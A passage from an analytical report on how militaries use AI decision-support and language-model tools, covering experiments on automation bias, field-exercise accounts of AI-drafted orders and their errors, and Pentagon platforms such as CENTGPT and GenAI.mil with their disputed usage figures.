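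According to the abstract, explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the system's recommendations, which would be a clear benefit. But an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or very demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. To tell the two effects apart, researchers would need to explain both sound and faulty recommendations and see whether the explanations raised approval of only the sound ones.

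A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper, noted from the paper's results that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations and wants more research on the conditions that increase or reduce reliance.

### Australian trainees who ignored the labels

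For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian team (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues) showed filmed scenes to 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol and decided whether to shoot a stranger who came into view. Some clips carried labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees made the right decision.

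The trainees made many mistakes that correct labels could have prevented. In clips where the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera, the published estimates for clearer video imply that trainees chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29 percent when it was a camera, meaning they usually shot the person holding the camera. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect, but it found no sign that correct labels did much to prevent this error.

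Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The trainees could also see the scene for themselves, and the researchers suggest that people prefer their own eyes to a machine's output. A supply officer reading about a depot 200 kilometres away cannot see it directly.

### Over-reliance outside the laboratory

The best-known military case of over-reliance predates modern AI. In 2003, American Patriot crews trusted the system's automatic classification of aircraft over human observations that contradicted it (War on the Rocks, 2026). The errors contributed to the downing of two friendly aircraft, which killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that the crews' established practice favoured the automated settings. The errors therefore came partly from how the organisation had taught people to use the system.

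The same distinction matters for Lavender, which Israel used to identify suspected Hamas members in Gaza. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a report in the magazine *+972* that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for the system's choices, although it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. *Black Box Warfare* itself mentions reports of approvals in as little as 20 seconds, as another reader pointed out on Schneier's blog. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, think the early accounts that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

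These reports are compatible with the aversion found in the Israeli experiments. An officer may distrust software and still approve its targets quickly because a commander has ordered it or because hundreds more are waiting. An experiment on individuals can miss problems caused by orders and workload.

People can also reject correct advice from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

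In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, there circulated across the American military a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). According to Keating, forces were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered the error.

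Keating calls this an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That may be right, but the public accounts do not explain how the analyst used the software or how the error was discovered. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford University researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out uncertainty and failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from. The people who received the report were in a weaker position than the cadets, who at least had a picture of the aircraft.

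### Why the results differ

The most important difference may be how often the machine is wrong. Each cadet received about nine pieces of advice, of which four or five were wrong. A headquarters would soon stop trusting software that poor. But if a summariser gets 98 sentences out of 100 right, an officer who checks its work will nearly always find it correct, and checking will come to seem like a waste of time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The experiments may therefore underestimate the bias that good software produces.

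High stakes seem to make people more cautious. In the Israeli experiments, aversion to machine advice was strongest when many civilians might suffer. Few officers feel the same alarm about a sentence in a supply summary, so they may accept it more readily, even though a mistake about ammunition can lead to deaths later. This inference from the targeting results is plausible, but the experiments did not test it.

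Under time pressure, an officer may accept the software's answer unchecked because it is available, or keep an earlier judgement because reconsidering takes effort. The aircraft task limited the time for the first answer, which is different from the pressure of a commander waiting for a briefing. These experiments barely test the effects of fatigue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian trainees watched about four minutes of video, whereas a staff officer may be ten hours into a night shift.

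Training and warnings also seem to matter, though how much is unclear. The Australian warning may have made participants indifferent to correct labels as well as wrong ones. Good training would teach officers which outputs to doubt, since general suspicion makes them slower without necessarily making them more accurate.

### Reading a summary without a first answer

None of these experiments tested staff officers reading machine-written summaries. Such a study may exist, but the experiments on military users discussed here mainly involved identifying and attacking targets.

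*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. This is the closest sample to command staffs, since many such officers go on to senior command and staff posts. They judged descriptions of AI systems with varying features, which let Lushenko estimate how each feature affected trust in using AI for strategic decisions. Officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, greater precision, some human control and international oversight. The survey measured stated attitudes, and an officer who insists on human control when asked may still approve a summary late at night without reading it.

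The trial of SmartBook probably involved the task closest to command staff work. Its users checked the system's sources less as they grew used to it, but the trial involved only ten analysts and had no comparison group.

Participants in the aircraft task also have a protection that summary readers lack, because they answer before they see the advice and can easily notice a disagreement. Officers open a summary because they have not read the reports. An officer who reads there that a bridge is open has no earlier answer for it to conflict with, so counting changed answers cannot measure reliance on summaries.

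Researchers could measure how often errors in a machine-written summary mislead officers by giving two groups the same original reports but different summaries. One group would get an accurate summary, and the other would get one with a few planted errors and omissions. After a normal period of work, each officer would brief a commander. If 70 percent of the officers with the altered summary wrongly said that a bridge was open, against 5 percent of those with the accurate one, the planted error would have misled about 65 percent of the officers who received it. A third group could receive the altered summary under a staff officer's name, which would show whether officers trust the software in particular or summaries in general.

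## Accounts from field exercises

In a field exercise, a whole staff uses the software for days, with the deadlines and tiredness that laboratory experiments leave out. But hardly anyone counts the errors, and most of the public evidence comes from later accounts by officers who took part.

### Three orders at Fort Polk

The fullest account is *Artificial Staff, Human Command* (Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, 2026), by three captains on the staff of the 3rd Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division. It describes how the brigade used AI at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where visiting brigades fight a resident opposing force. The Modern War Institute at West Point published the article in April 2026, the month of the exercise.

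The staff produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each. It also sent its battalions a warning order, which is early notice of a coming task, within an hour of receiving the division's order. Under an Army rule, a headquarters may use a third of the available time and must leave the rest to its subordinates. An order that takes 23 hours meets this rule if the division's order arrives at least 69 hours before the operation. The captains say that most brigades at the training centre are significantly slower, but give no figures.

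*3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) transcribes the account that the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, gave reporters in June. Bell said that a warning order took under half an hour and that the staff used the time saved for wargaming, in which planners work through a plan move by move against the enemy's likely reactions. Wargaming took a little over four hours on average. Before the defensive battle, the brigade finished its order 72 hours early, whereas brigades there usually publish theirs about when the enemy's scouts set out. The battalions built every obstacle they had planned and added more, and the defence held.

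The early order probably helped, but the brigade also had more than 500 drones, new jamming equipment and a year of preparation. Neither account can separate the effect of the AI from that of other factors.

### From a spoken plan to a draft order

The captains think that one technique deserves the Army's attention most. It turns a planner's spoken explanation into a formatted order:

1. The commander, the operations officer and the lead plans officer worked out the plan by hand at a map.
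2. In the twelfth hour of planning, the plans officer put on a headset and talked through the operation in sequence for twenty minutes, covering terrain, routes, objectives and what to do if events took another turn. The intelligence and fire support officers added details.
3. A transcription tool recorded everything they said.
4. An AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders rewrote the transcript in the required format.
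5. Thirty minutes after the talk, the staff had a first draft to check and correct.

Without the software, somebody has to take notes, interpret them and write the paragraphs, and some of the commander's meaning gets lost. The task suits a language model because the content already exists and the format is fixed. An officer can also compare each sentence with the transcript. But the transcript contains only what people said, so if the planner forgets to say who guards a bridge, the draft will contain either a gap or a guess.

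The staff had the draft before the thirteenth hour, which left about ten of the 23 hours for checking, wargaming and coordination. If a conventional staff needed six hours to write the same draft (an invented figure), its order would take 28 to 29 hours. Saving five to six hours would be useful, but most of the planning time went on other work.

This was one of five uses that the captains found valuable.

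| Use | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the mission | Extracted tasks, restrictions and deadlines from the division's order | Interpreted and checked the list |
| Mission analysis | Sorted the documents into a structured draft | Chose the essential tasks and judged assumptions and risks |
| Turning speech into an order | Put the spoken plan into the Army's format | Devised and explained the plan |
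| Producing related documents | Drafted warning orders, timelines and coordination tables | Assessed the plan itself |
| Questioning the plan | Suggested weak points, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through half an hour early | Took the questions to a staff meeting |

The last use carries the least risk, because a poor question wastes a minute of the meeting, while a wrong deadline can go straight into an order.

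Bell also described a use closer to the problem of unread reports. Drones generated more than 25,000 short reports in ten days, about one every 35 seconds, and the intelligence section processed them all with a chatbot it had built. Neither Bell nor the captains say how many reports the chatbot misread or left out.

### Decisions the staff kept

The staff did not ask the software for courses of action. People also set the commander's intent (a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired result), chose the decisive part of the operation, accepted risks, authorised fire and signed the orders. Lajeunesse and colleagues argue that these decisions belong to command and that no officer may delegate them to a machine.

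Bell agrees about the commander's intent, but his reason for excluding courses of action is technical. He said that large language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". A better model could overcome this objection but not the captains'. The software in the DASH and COA-GPT tests wrote courses of action with some success. The brigade chose not to use AI to write them, so its exercise does not show how good such plans would have been.

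The software is also hard to keep out of a decision entirely. The planners worked partly from a list of tasks and restrictions it had extracted. If the list left out an instruction to keep a bridge intact, the staff could plan to destroy the bridge without knowing they were disobeying the division. The captains believe the software made fewer mistakes than people scanning the order by hand, but they give no count for either.

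Outside the headquarters, the brigade used AI much more directly in attacks. Bell said that software on some drones recognised targets and helped units call for mortar fire or send attack drones. In some cases less than a minute passed between identifying a target and firing, which left little time for a person to authorise the attack.

### Errors the staff caught

According to the Modern War Institute article, the machine-written drafts contained wrong unit names, inverted phase lines, invented control measures, and travel times off by 30 to 60 minutes. Control measures are the lines, points and areas that an order marks on the map to coordinate movement and fire. A phase line is a control measure, often drawn along a road or stream, that units use to coordinate the timing of their movements. The brigade's section chiefs caught the errors before the orders went out.

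The captains warn that any of these errors could have led to troops firing on their own side, units failing to meet, or a loss of coordination at a critical moment. Inverted phase lines, for example, could lead to friendly fire. Suppose a battalion is to stop at a line called Oak, and the artillery may fire freely beyond a line called Elm, two kilometres further on. If the draft swaps the names, the battalion advances to Elm while the artillery may fire at anything beyond Oak, which puts the soldiers where the gunners expect only the enemy. The faulty order would still read well, which is why the captains call this kind of error "hidden confidence".

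Wrong travel times are less dramatic but could be just as harmful. Infantry walking at 3 kilometres an hour cover 1.5 to 3 kilometres in 30 to 60 minutes. A company that sets out 30 to 60 minutes late may arrive after the artillery covering its approach has stopped firing. A wrong unit name gives a task to a battalion that has not prepared for it and leaves the intended battalion unaware of it.

An officer can find all four kinds of error by checking the draft's statements against the division's order, a map or a calculation. The list does not cover omissions, such as a task in the division's order that is missing from the draft, perhaps because they are harder to spot.

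### Working without a connection

The captains stress that their tools ran in a benign, connected and unclassified setting. In a war, jamming or damage could cut a headquarters off from a model hosted in a commercial cloud, and a careless officer could expose secrets by entering them into an unclassified tool. They want models that run on the Army's own computers near the front. They also advise staffs to find out which tools work on a poor connection and to practise planning without any of them.

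Bell, by contrast, described communications at Fort Polk as heavily contested. The likely explanation is that the brigade protected its connection well. Its command posts used cables inside, removed Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, and relied mainly on SpaceX's Starshield satellite service. The opposing force never located either post. The main post, which did most of the planning, also spent its first four days at an airfield before moving into the exercise area. Neither account describes the staff having to plan without its AI tools.

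Other headquarters may be easier to find. Defense News' *France puts mobile corps command to the test in major war scenario* (2026) describes an exercise that the French 1st Army Corps held in the same month. Three lieutenants playing the enemy located its forward command post fairly easily by tracking its electronic emissions, then confirmed the position with a drone. Two days later a decoy post slowed them down. The forward post holds about 50 people and depends on its connection to Lille, where about 90 percent of the staff and the main data systems stay. The corps did not yet have AI for processing data in the exercise, but it plans to add it, which will increase that dependence.

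### AI as the corps headquarters

The US Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas used software to simulate the corps headquarters above a student division staff. *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by Thad Weist, an instructor there, describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students acted as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division. A division staff needs its corps to send it guidance, intelligence and news of neighbouring divisions. The college had only one officer for this job, from the medical service, who was not an expert in targeting or intelligence collection.

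That officer used a language model on Vantage, a data platform made by Palantir. The model drew on Army doctrine, the corps order, summaries from earlier years and the students' own plans. It wrote daily updates on three divisions, estimates of damage to the enemy and warnings of new threats, such as rocket launchers near a river crossing. When the organisers made a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the model proposed two new questions for the intelligence staff about a gap that might open between the divisions.

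This seems a good use of AI for training, but it provides little evidence of accuracy, because the model was helping to write a fictional war. A rocket launcher that the model invents is a useful problem for students in an exercise, but it would be a hallucination in a real intelligence summary.

The same applies to what Weist considers the most significant discovery. The organisers fed the model's summaries back into the system, and by the third day it was predicting the enemy's order of march, speed and objectives five days ahead. Feeding the summaries back helps keep a fictional enemy consistent. In a real headquarters, the model would be using its own earlier guesses as evidence, and a mistake on the first day could affect every later forecast.

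The documents also became much longer. Intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but the model's averaged 20. At two minutes a page, reading one would take 40 minutes instead of six. Weist presents the greater depth as an advantage, though he warns that such exercises may produce "voluminous but shallow" documents. Unless the extra pages lead someone to act differently, they only add to the workload of a staff that already has more to read than it can manage.

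Weist also considers it a success that the model let a non-expert issue guidance on artillery and intelligence. Yet he warns that the model may hallucinate damage estimates and that officers under time pressure may accept its output uncritically. At Fort Polk, section chiefs caught the errors because they knew their fields. An officer without that knowledge could notice a wrong unit name but would probably miss an unworkable artillery plan.

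### Exercises with a comparison team

Swedish and Norwegian researchers tested AI in military planning during Comprehensive Shield, a three-week exercise for master's students in Norway in June 2025. Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025) describes three teams planning for the same scenario. One used NATO's planning method without AI, another used the same method with AI, and the third used AI with a method based on systems thinking and design.

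The NATO-method team with AI used it continuously and reported less mental strain, deeper insight and better support for decisions. The design team used it less because the tool did not suit its way of working. The comparison improves on Fort Polk, but each method had only one team, so a difference between the teams may simply reflect who was in them. The university reports the participants' impressions and gives no scores or error counts.

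*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), by Weist and Major Skyler Kepley in Small Wars Journal, reports a smaller comparison from the college in Kansas. Fourteen students analysed a mission with little help from AI, and two others built AI tools for the same task. The larger team took about five hours and the pair took two, or roughly 70 hours of labour against four, although the larger team's time included rehearsing its briefing.

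Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent excluding slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the tools could not draw. The AI briefing also lacked risk assessments because the students' instructions had not covered them properly. The rating measures similarity to the human briefing, so a mistake that both teams made would count as a match. The article does not mention an independent scorer.

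The Pentagon used a stronger test design in early 2024. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tested generative AI to draft supply plans in latest GIDE 9* reports that one team of staff officers used AI for a logistics task while another worked in the usual way. The assessors did not know which team had produced which work, so enthusiasm for the software or dislike of it could not affect the scores. The officer in charge said that the AI had a lot of value for certain uses, but the article does not give the scores.

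### Errors nobody caught

The Fort Polk captains say their section chiefs caught the errors because of training and discipline. That may be right, but a list of caught errors does not show how many were missed. If the section chiefs caught 20 errors, they might have missed none or 20 more, and checking the drafts would have felt much the same to them either way. Some missed errors would have shown up when units went to the wrong place, but others would have done no harm that day or looked like ordinary confusion.

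Two officers can estimate how many errors they have missed in a draft by checking it separately and comparing their lists. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8, or 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. If only four errors appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30. They have found 18 of these, so about 12 remain. The method assumes that the officers find errors independently, but some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so the true number is usually higher.

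Official accounts also concentrate on volume and speed. In May 2026 a NATO corps headquarters led by the British Army held an exercise on disused platforms at Charing Cross station in London. The British Army's *Deep Underground* says up to 500 staff processed more than ten terabytes of data a day. According to Soldier's *Underground op at Charing Cross* (2026), the decision support software, Asgard Decide, can reduce 1,000 images of enemy targets to the 20 that matter and turn days of staff work into hours. Neither source gives an accuracy figure. The important number is how many of the 980 rejected images showed something the staff needed, and estimating it would require somebody to check a sample.

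People who write such accounts often have an interest in the experiment's success. One of the three captains was the brigade's innovation officer, and the 101st is the Army's lead division for experiments with air assault. Their error list is still some of the most credible evidence in the article, because they had little to gain from publishing it. Their general claims about speed and quality call for more caution, because units whose experiments fail are less likely to write about them.

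Chapa and Cantu (2025) give a less favourable account in *Human-Machine Planning*. They used surveys and the supplier's usage records to study four planning exercises in 2024 and 2025 at the US Marine Corps' staff college, where some students had a language model. Most participants struggled to get anything useful from the model, and they used it less as planning went on. Those who kept using it reported better answers later, but people who got poor answers had probably stopped by then.

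Chapa and Cantu also found that students were more willing to use the model outside their own field. An artillery officer was keener to use it to plan supply or information operations than to plan artillery. Students working in their own specialities often learned nothing new from the model, so they relied on it most in fields where they were least able to recognise its mistakes.

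## Routine use in headquarters offices

The most widespread military use of language models is for ordinary office work. Staff use a chat tool to write emails, memos, performance reviews and reports. No assessors observe this work, so the evidence is mainly user counts and officials' remarks. Two American examples are CENTGPT, which serves a single headquarters on a secret network, and GenAI.mil, which serves the whole Department of Defense on an unclassified network.

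### CENTGPT at US Central Command

Central Command directs American forces in the Middle East and Central Asia. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, its staff suddenly had to summarise many more meetings and send the summaries to the Joint Staff, the National Security Council and others. AFCEA's *U.S. Central Command Employs Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence* reports that users asked the command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, for help. Her office tried to use software to summarise recordings of the meetings and fit the summaries into each recipient's template.

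Moore told a conference in October 2024 that this had been much harder than expected. The list of people presenting at crisis meetings kept changing, and her team could not find a prompt that reliably produced useful summaries. According to TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches*, recipients also disagreed about what was important. A better model would solve only part of this problem, because a supply officer and a National Security Council official need different things from the same meeting. Someone still has to tell the software what each of them needs.

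In early 2024 the command put a language model on SIPRNet, the American military's secret network, and found three more successful uses.

| Use | What the software does | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Writes or completes code | The program fails or gives a visibly wrong result |
| Disclosure review | Picks out documents that are probably safe to release to the public or an ally | A disclosure officer reads the document, or a recipient sees something they should not |
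| Office tasks | Answers questions and points to passages in long documents | The user reads the passage |

Moore thinks the model suited programming because mistakes show up quickly. That is broadly right, although a program that adds up fuel figures wrongly may still run. Mistakes in disclosure review are harder to find. In an invented example, the software marks 8,000 documents as safe to release and is right about 99.5 percent of them. The other 40 should stay secret, but an officer would have to read all 8,000 to be sure of finding them. Moore described the software's role as a "first triage" for the disclosure officers, so the time it saves depends on how many of the documents they still read.

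The model again performed less well than the command had hoped when summarising many documents at once. Staff found it more useful for locating the part of a document they needed. The officer then reads the original words, which protects against hallucinations and summaries that leave out the source's uncertainty, but not against the model missing the right passage.

By October 2024 CENTGPT had more than 500 users, and the number online at once had grown from single digits to nearly 50. Each user had to sign a statement accepting responsibility for checking the output. Moore said that staff do check it, because they understand their subject and can judge the material faster than anyone else. His reasoning may not hold when staff work outside their own fields, which is where the Marine students in Chapa and Cantu's study were most eager to use a model.

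Models have improved much since then, and officers now describe meeting summaries as routine. In *How to Become the AI-Empowered Iron Major*, Champion (2025) imagines a major who, in the sixth meeting of the day, gives a chat tool the transcript and a stack of alert messages. The tool returns a summary, a list of tasks and a slide, which the major spot-checks before going home at 18:15. Unlike Central Command's first attempt, this summary is for one person who attended the meeting and knows what the next day's briefing requires.

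Champion, an Army lieutenant colonel, also suggests recording meetings that overlap and having the tool summarise the ones the officer missed. The officer can play back the recording if a meeting was important, but may have only the summary to judge whether it was. Champion warns that the output can be confident and "flat wrong". Champion's story is an illustration rather than a timed trial.

### The launch of GenAI.mil

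On 9 December 2025, a message reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on Pentagon computers. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reports that people in one Army office wondered whether someone had hacked them. The message was genuine, and Defense Secretary Hegseth told every member of the department to start using the new platform immediately and make AI part of their daily battle rhythm.

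*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), an announcement by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), names Google's Gemini for Government as the first model on the platform. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that ChatGPT can handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. A defence official recommended Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for work with text.

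Early users told DefenseScoop they were writing award nominations, memos, performance reviews and orders. An infantry corporal used the platform to draft standing procedures for his company and said the draft covered points he had not considered. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable, though they lacked the Army's own terms and contained some "AI slop". Both men warned that the output could be wrong.

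A defence official said that Gemini appeared by default to draw on a stored collection of web pages as well as the user's own documents, and called this default "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn it off, but the official said they had received no training and would not know to look for the setting. This is one anonymous view from the platform's second week, and Google was already placing citation markers beside material from the web pages. Still, it matters a great deal to a staff officer whether a sentence came from the unit's own order or from a website.

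Training has since begun on a small scale. By June 2026, about 50,000 people had signed up for an hour-long course with Google, roughly one for every 30 users the Pentagon claimed at the time.

GenAI.mil also reaches only part of a headquarters' work. It runs on an unclassified network, whereas Moore said her team at Central Command did almost everything on the secret one. Harper (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that the Pentagon plans to put commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, warned at the same conference that the department lacks the computing capacity to use AI in everything. Until the models reach the classified networks, the platform's user numbers mostly reflect office work across the department and are weak evidence of how staffs plan operations.

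### Daily users or all users

In the best-known claim about the platform, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a think tank on 12 June 2026 that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were "using AI every day" (Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). News outlets interpreted the figure differently. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reported 1.5 million daily users, while *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) treated the figure as everyone who uses the technology, or about 43 percent of employees.

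Michael's figure of 1.5 million was almost certainly a count of everyone who had ever used the platform. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop in early February that GenAI.mil had had 1.1 million "unique users" to date, and another official gave a figure of more than 1.2 million in April. In an announcement about a change taking effect on 26 June, the CDAO said that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" it. Kelley (2026) reported a total of almost 1.7 million on 2 July in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Michael's figure fits this series of running totals. If it were a daily figure, more than nine in ten of the people who had ever tried the platform would have been using it every day.

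The most useful figure for regular use came in September from James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense. Harper reports that Mazol said 1.7 million people had used the platform and estimated that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day". That half million is about 29 percent of the platform's users and roughly one in six of the 3 million people Mazol counted in the department.

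*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared two days after Mazol spoke. Its figure conflicts with the total of 1.7 million, since a week's users cannot outnumber all users. Mazol may have repeated July's total, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have attracted more people since then. The two officials may also have counted differently. Neither figure changes the estimate of half a million daily users, which nobody else has confirmed.

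The starting figure of 80,000 is equally imprecise. Michael dated it to December 2025, and Mazol to the start of the administration in January 2025. Either way, it counts people using generative AI anywhere in the department, including on older tools such as the Air Force's NIPRGPT. Use has clearly grown a great deal, but some of the growth came from people moving to a new platform.

High usage is also weak evidence that the tool is useful, because the defence secretary has ordered people to use it. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil. Near-daily use by half a million people is better evidence, because it is easier to make people log in once than to make them keep coming back.

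### A report to Congress in five hours

Michael also said at the Hudson Institute that a hypothetical employee writing an annual report could give the software all the papers and get a draft in five hours, compared with 200 hours of "staffing time" without it.

He named no report and cited no study. He was giving an example of what people had found they could do, so the figures are best read as an illustration. They may also measure different things. The 200 hours are "staffing time", which could include research, meetings and approvals, while the five hours are the time needed for a draft. If an officer had 300 pages of source papers and read them at two minutes a page, the reading alone would take ten hours. Five hours is therefore plausible only if the material is short, somebody already knows it well, or nobody reads all of it.

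When the interviewer asked about hallucinations, Michael pointed to training, written policies and guardrails, and compared the risks to those of a web browser. He described no check on the reports themselves. The browser comparison is poor here because rules about what employees may search for do not help them find a wrong figure in a draft.

In a second account, Glassman says he told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report due to Congress. About a week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman did not name the report, and the praise came from the team that wrote it. Rogelberg writes that it is not yet clear whether such work is any good, and the Pentagon did not answer her request for comment.

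Headquarters offices have good reason to want faster reports. *Defense Management* (2022), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the number of new reporting requirements for the Department of Defense rose from 513 in fiscal year 2000 to 1,429 in 2020. Some of these call for a briefing instead of a written report. Even if each of the 2020 requirements took 200 hours and software saved 195 of those hours, the total saving would be about 279,000 hours, or a year's work for about 155 people. That would greatly help the offices concerned, but it is a tiny share of the department's labour.

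Drafting is also only one step in producing a report. In the process GAO describes, a central office finds each requirement in new legislation and assigns it to a part of the department, which prepares the report, circulates it for review and signature, and delivers it. The central office told GAO that finding and assigning the requirements can take three to six months. Many parts of the department read the legislation themselves to get an earlier start, which duplicates the work. Two hundred hours is five weeks of work for one person, so a report could still take months even if nearly all of that work were removed.

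The review stage can catch errors if reviewers check the facts as well as the policy. How long they spend on the review is unclear. GAO found that the department had little data on how long each step took and recommended collecting it, and the department agreed. Those data would be the natural baseline for testing Michael's claim. GAO's study predates GenAI.mil by nearly four years, and the department had several reforms under way, so the process may have become faster for reasons unrelated to AI.

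### Canter's five stages of a task

By contrast, Samuel Canter, a civilian planner at the Pentagon, argues in *Automating the Action Officer* (2026) that action officers, the staff who handle the bureaucracy's daily work, have much the same duties as their predecessors in 1956. They still make charts, write papers, give briefings and seek agreement from other offices.

Canter wrote this in September 2026, when half a million people were using AI nearly every day. The two accounts are compatible because an officer can write a paper in an hour instead of a day and still send it through the same offices for the same approvals. Canter draws on experience in the Pentagon, the White House and the intelligence agencies, but gives no measurements. Headquarters in the field may be changing faster. The brigade at Fort Polk, for example, used AI to turn a spoken plan into an order.

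Canter divides a task into five stages. The example task, merging operational and intelligence reports into a new decision support tool, failed at every stage.

| Stage | What went wrong | What Canter would automate | What he leaves to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A deputy head signed the memo days before leaving and named no contacts | Starting tasks that fall due on a known date | Owning the task |
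| Assignment | It went to several wrong offices and was weeks overdue when it reached Canter | Matching tasks to offices | Tasks that fit no office |
| Analysis | The idea was new, and nobody had examined it critically enough | Breaking the problem into parts and arguing against the plan | Framing the problem first |
| Deliverable | It relied on technology that did not exist and gave senior executives more to report | Producing documents and tailoring them to their readers | Knowing what the organisation will accept and fund |
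| Implementation | It had detailed measures of progress but no body to oversee them | Collecting updates and compiling status reports | Making people care about the result |

Canter thinks automation would have improved the assignment and the analysis in his own example, but the task would still have failed. He also thinks too much automation might have made a bad idea look legitimate. A chat tool, for example, could have produced an excellent paper on a decision support system that had no network to run on.

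Canter expects software to consistently outperform people at assigning tasks, because it can read every organisation chart and regulation. GAO's findings partly support this. One part of the department told GAO that more than 90 percent of the reporting requirements it received were correctly assigned, but three others contested from 10 to 50 percent. Some of these disputes arose because the legislation was ambiguous or nobody was sure which office was best placed to respond. Software could route the clear cases quickly, but it would have no better basis than a person for deciding the disputed ones.

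For analysis, Canter wants officers to work out the core questions themselves before they turn to AI. This would give them some of the protection that participants in the aircraft experiments gained by answering before they saw the advice. But it takes time, so an officer with a report due soon will be tempted to skip it.

Canter's more ambitious proposal is to let steps run at the same time. While one program checks whether a task is feasible, a second could define its goals and a third could alert the offices it affects. This could save far more time than faster drafting, because papers spend much of the process waiting in queues. Canter also suggests that software might sometimes bypass an office when a late decision would be worse than an incompletely coordinated one. The bypassed office may, however, be the one that knows the network a paper relies on does not exist. Canter admits that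 bypassing offices is politically dangerous and would restrict it to programs that follow rules written by people, so that staff can trace the reason.

Champion also expects unclassified work to automate faster than classified work, because secret networks have no outside connection and differ in design. CENTGPT shows that a headquarters can put a model on such a network, but a staff may still end up with faster tools for office paperwork than for plans. Champion suggests starting a document on the unclassified side and adding the secret material later. This gets around the shortage of tools, but the model then has no access to the most important information.

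### Time saved and accuracy

Public claims of time savings rarely include a method of measurement. The CDAO says users have cut many tasks "from months to days" but does not name the tasks. Glassman told DefenseScoop that there will not necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains and compared the problem to measuring how much time word processors saved over typewriters. His point is reasonable for the department as a whole, but an office that writes the same report every year could easily record the hours it spends drafting, checking and correcting it.

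Surveys of civilian workplaces suggest that saving time with AI does not automatically increase output. Rogelberg cites analysts who found that AI saved workers up to an hour a day but raised productivity little or not at all. The analysts attributed this to too few people using it. In a survey by WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, more than half of workers had bypassed AI tools to do a job by hand, and only 9 percent trusted AI with complex tasks. Military offices may differ because their staff are under orders to use the tools.

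Outside scrutiny is also limited. Most federal agencies must submit a list of their uses of AI, but GAO notes that the Department of Defense is exempt. In a separate study of AI purchases at four agencies, including Defense, GAO recommended that the agencies require officials to collect lessons from these purchases systematically, and all four agreed. Such lessons could help future buyers but would not by themselves show how many errors the software makes in a memo.

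### More text for others to read

Faster drafting saves the writer time, but it can increase the total time a headquarters spends on a document if the document also gets longer. In an invented example, an officer takes four hours to write a two-page memo for 30 people, who each read a page in two minutes. The reading takes two hours in total, so the headquarters spends six hours on the memo. With a chat tool, the officer produces a six-page memo in one hour, but the reading takes six hours, so the total rises to seven.

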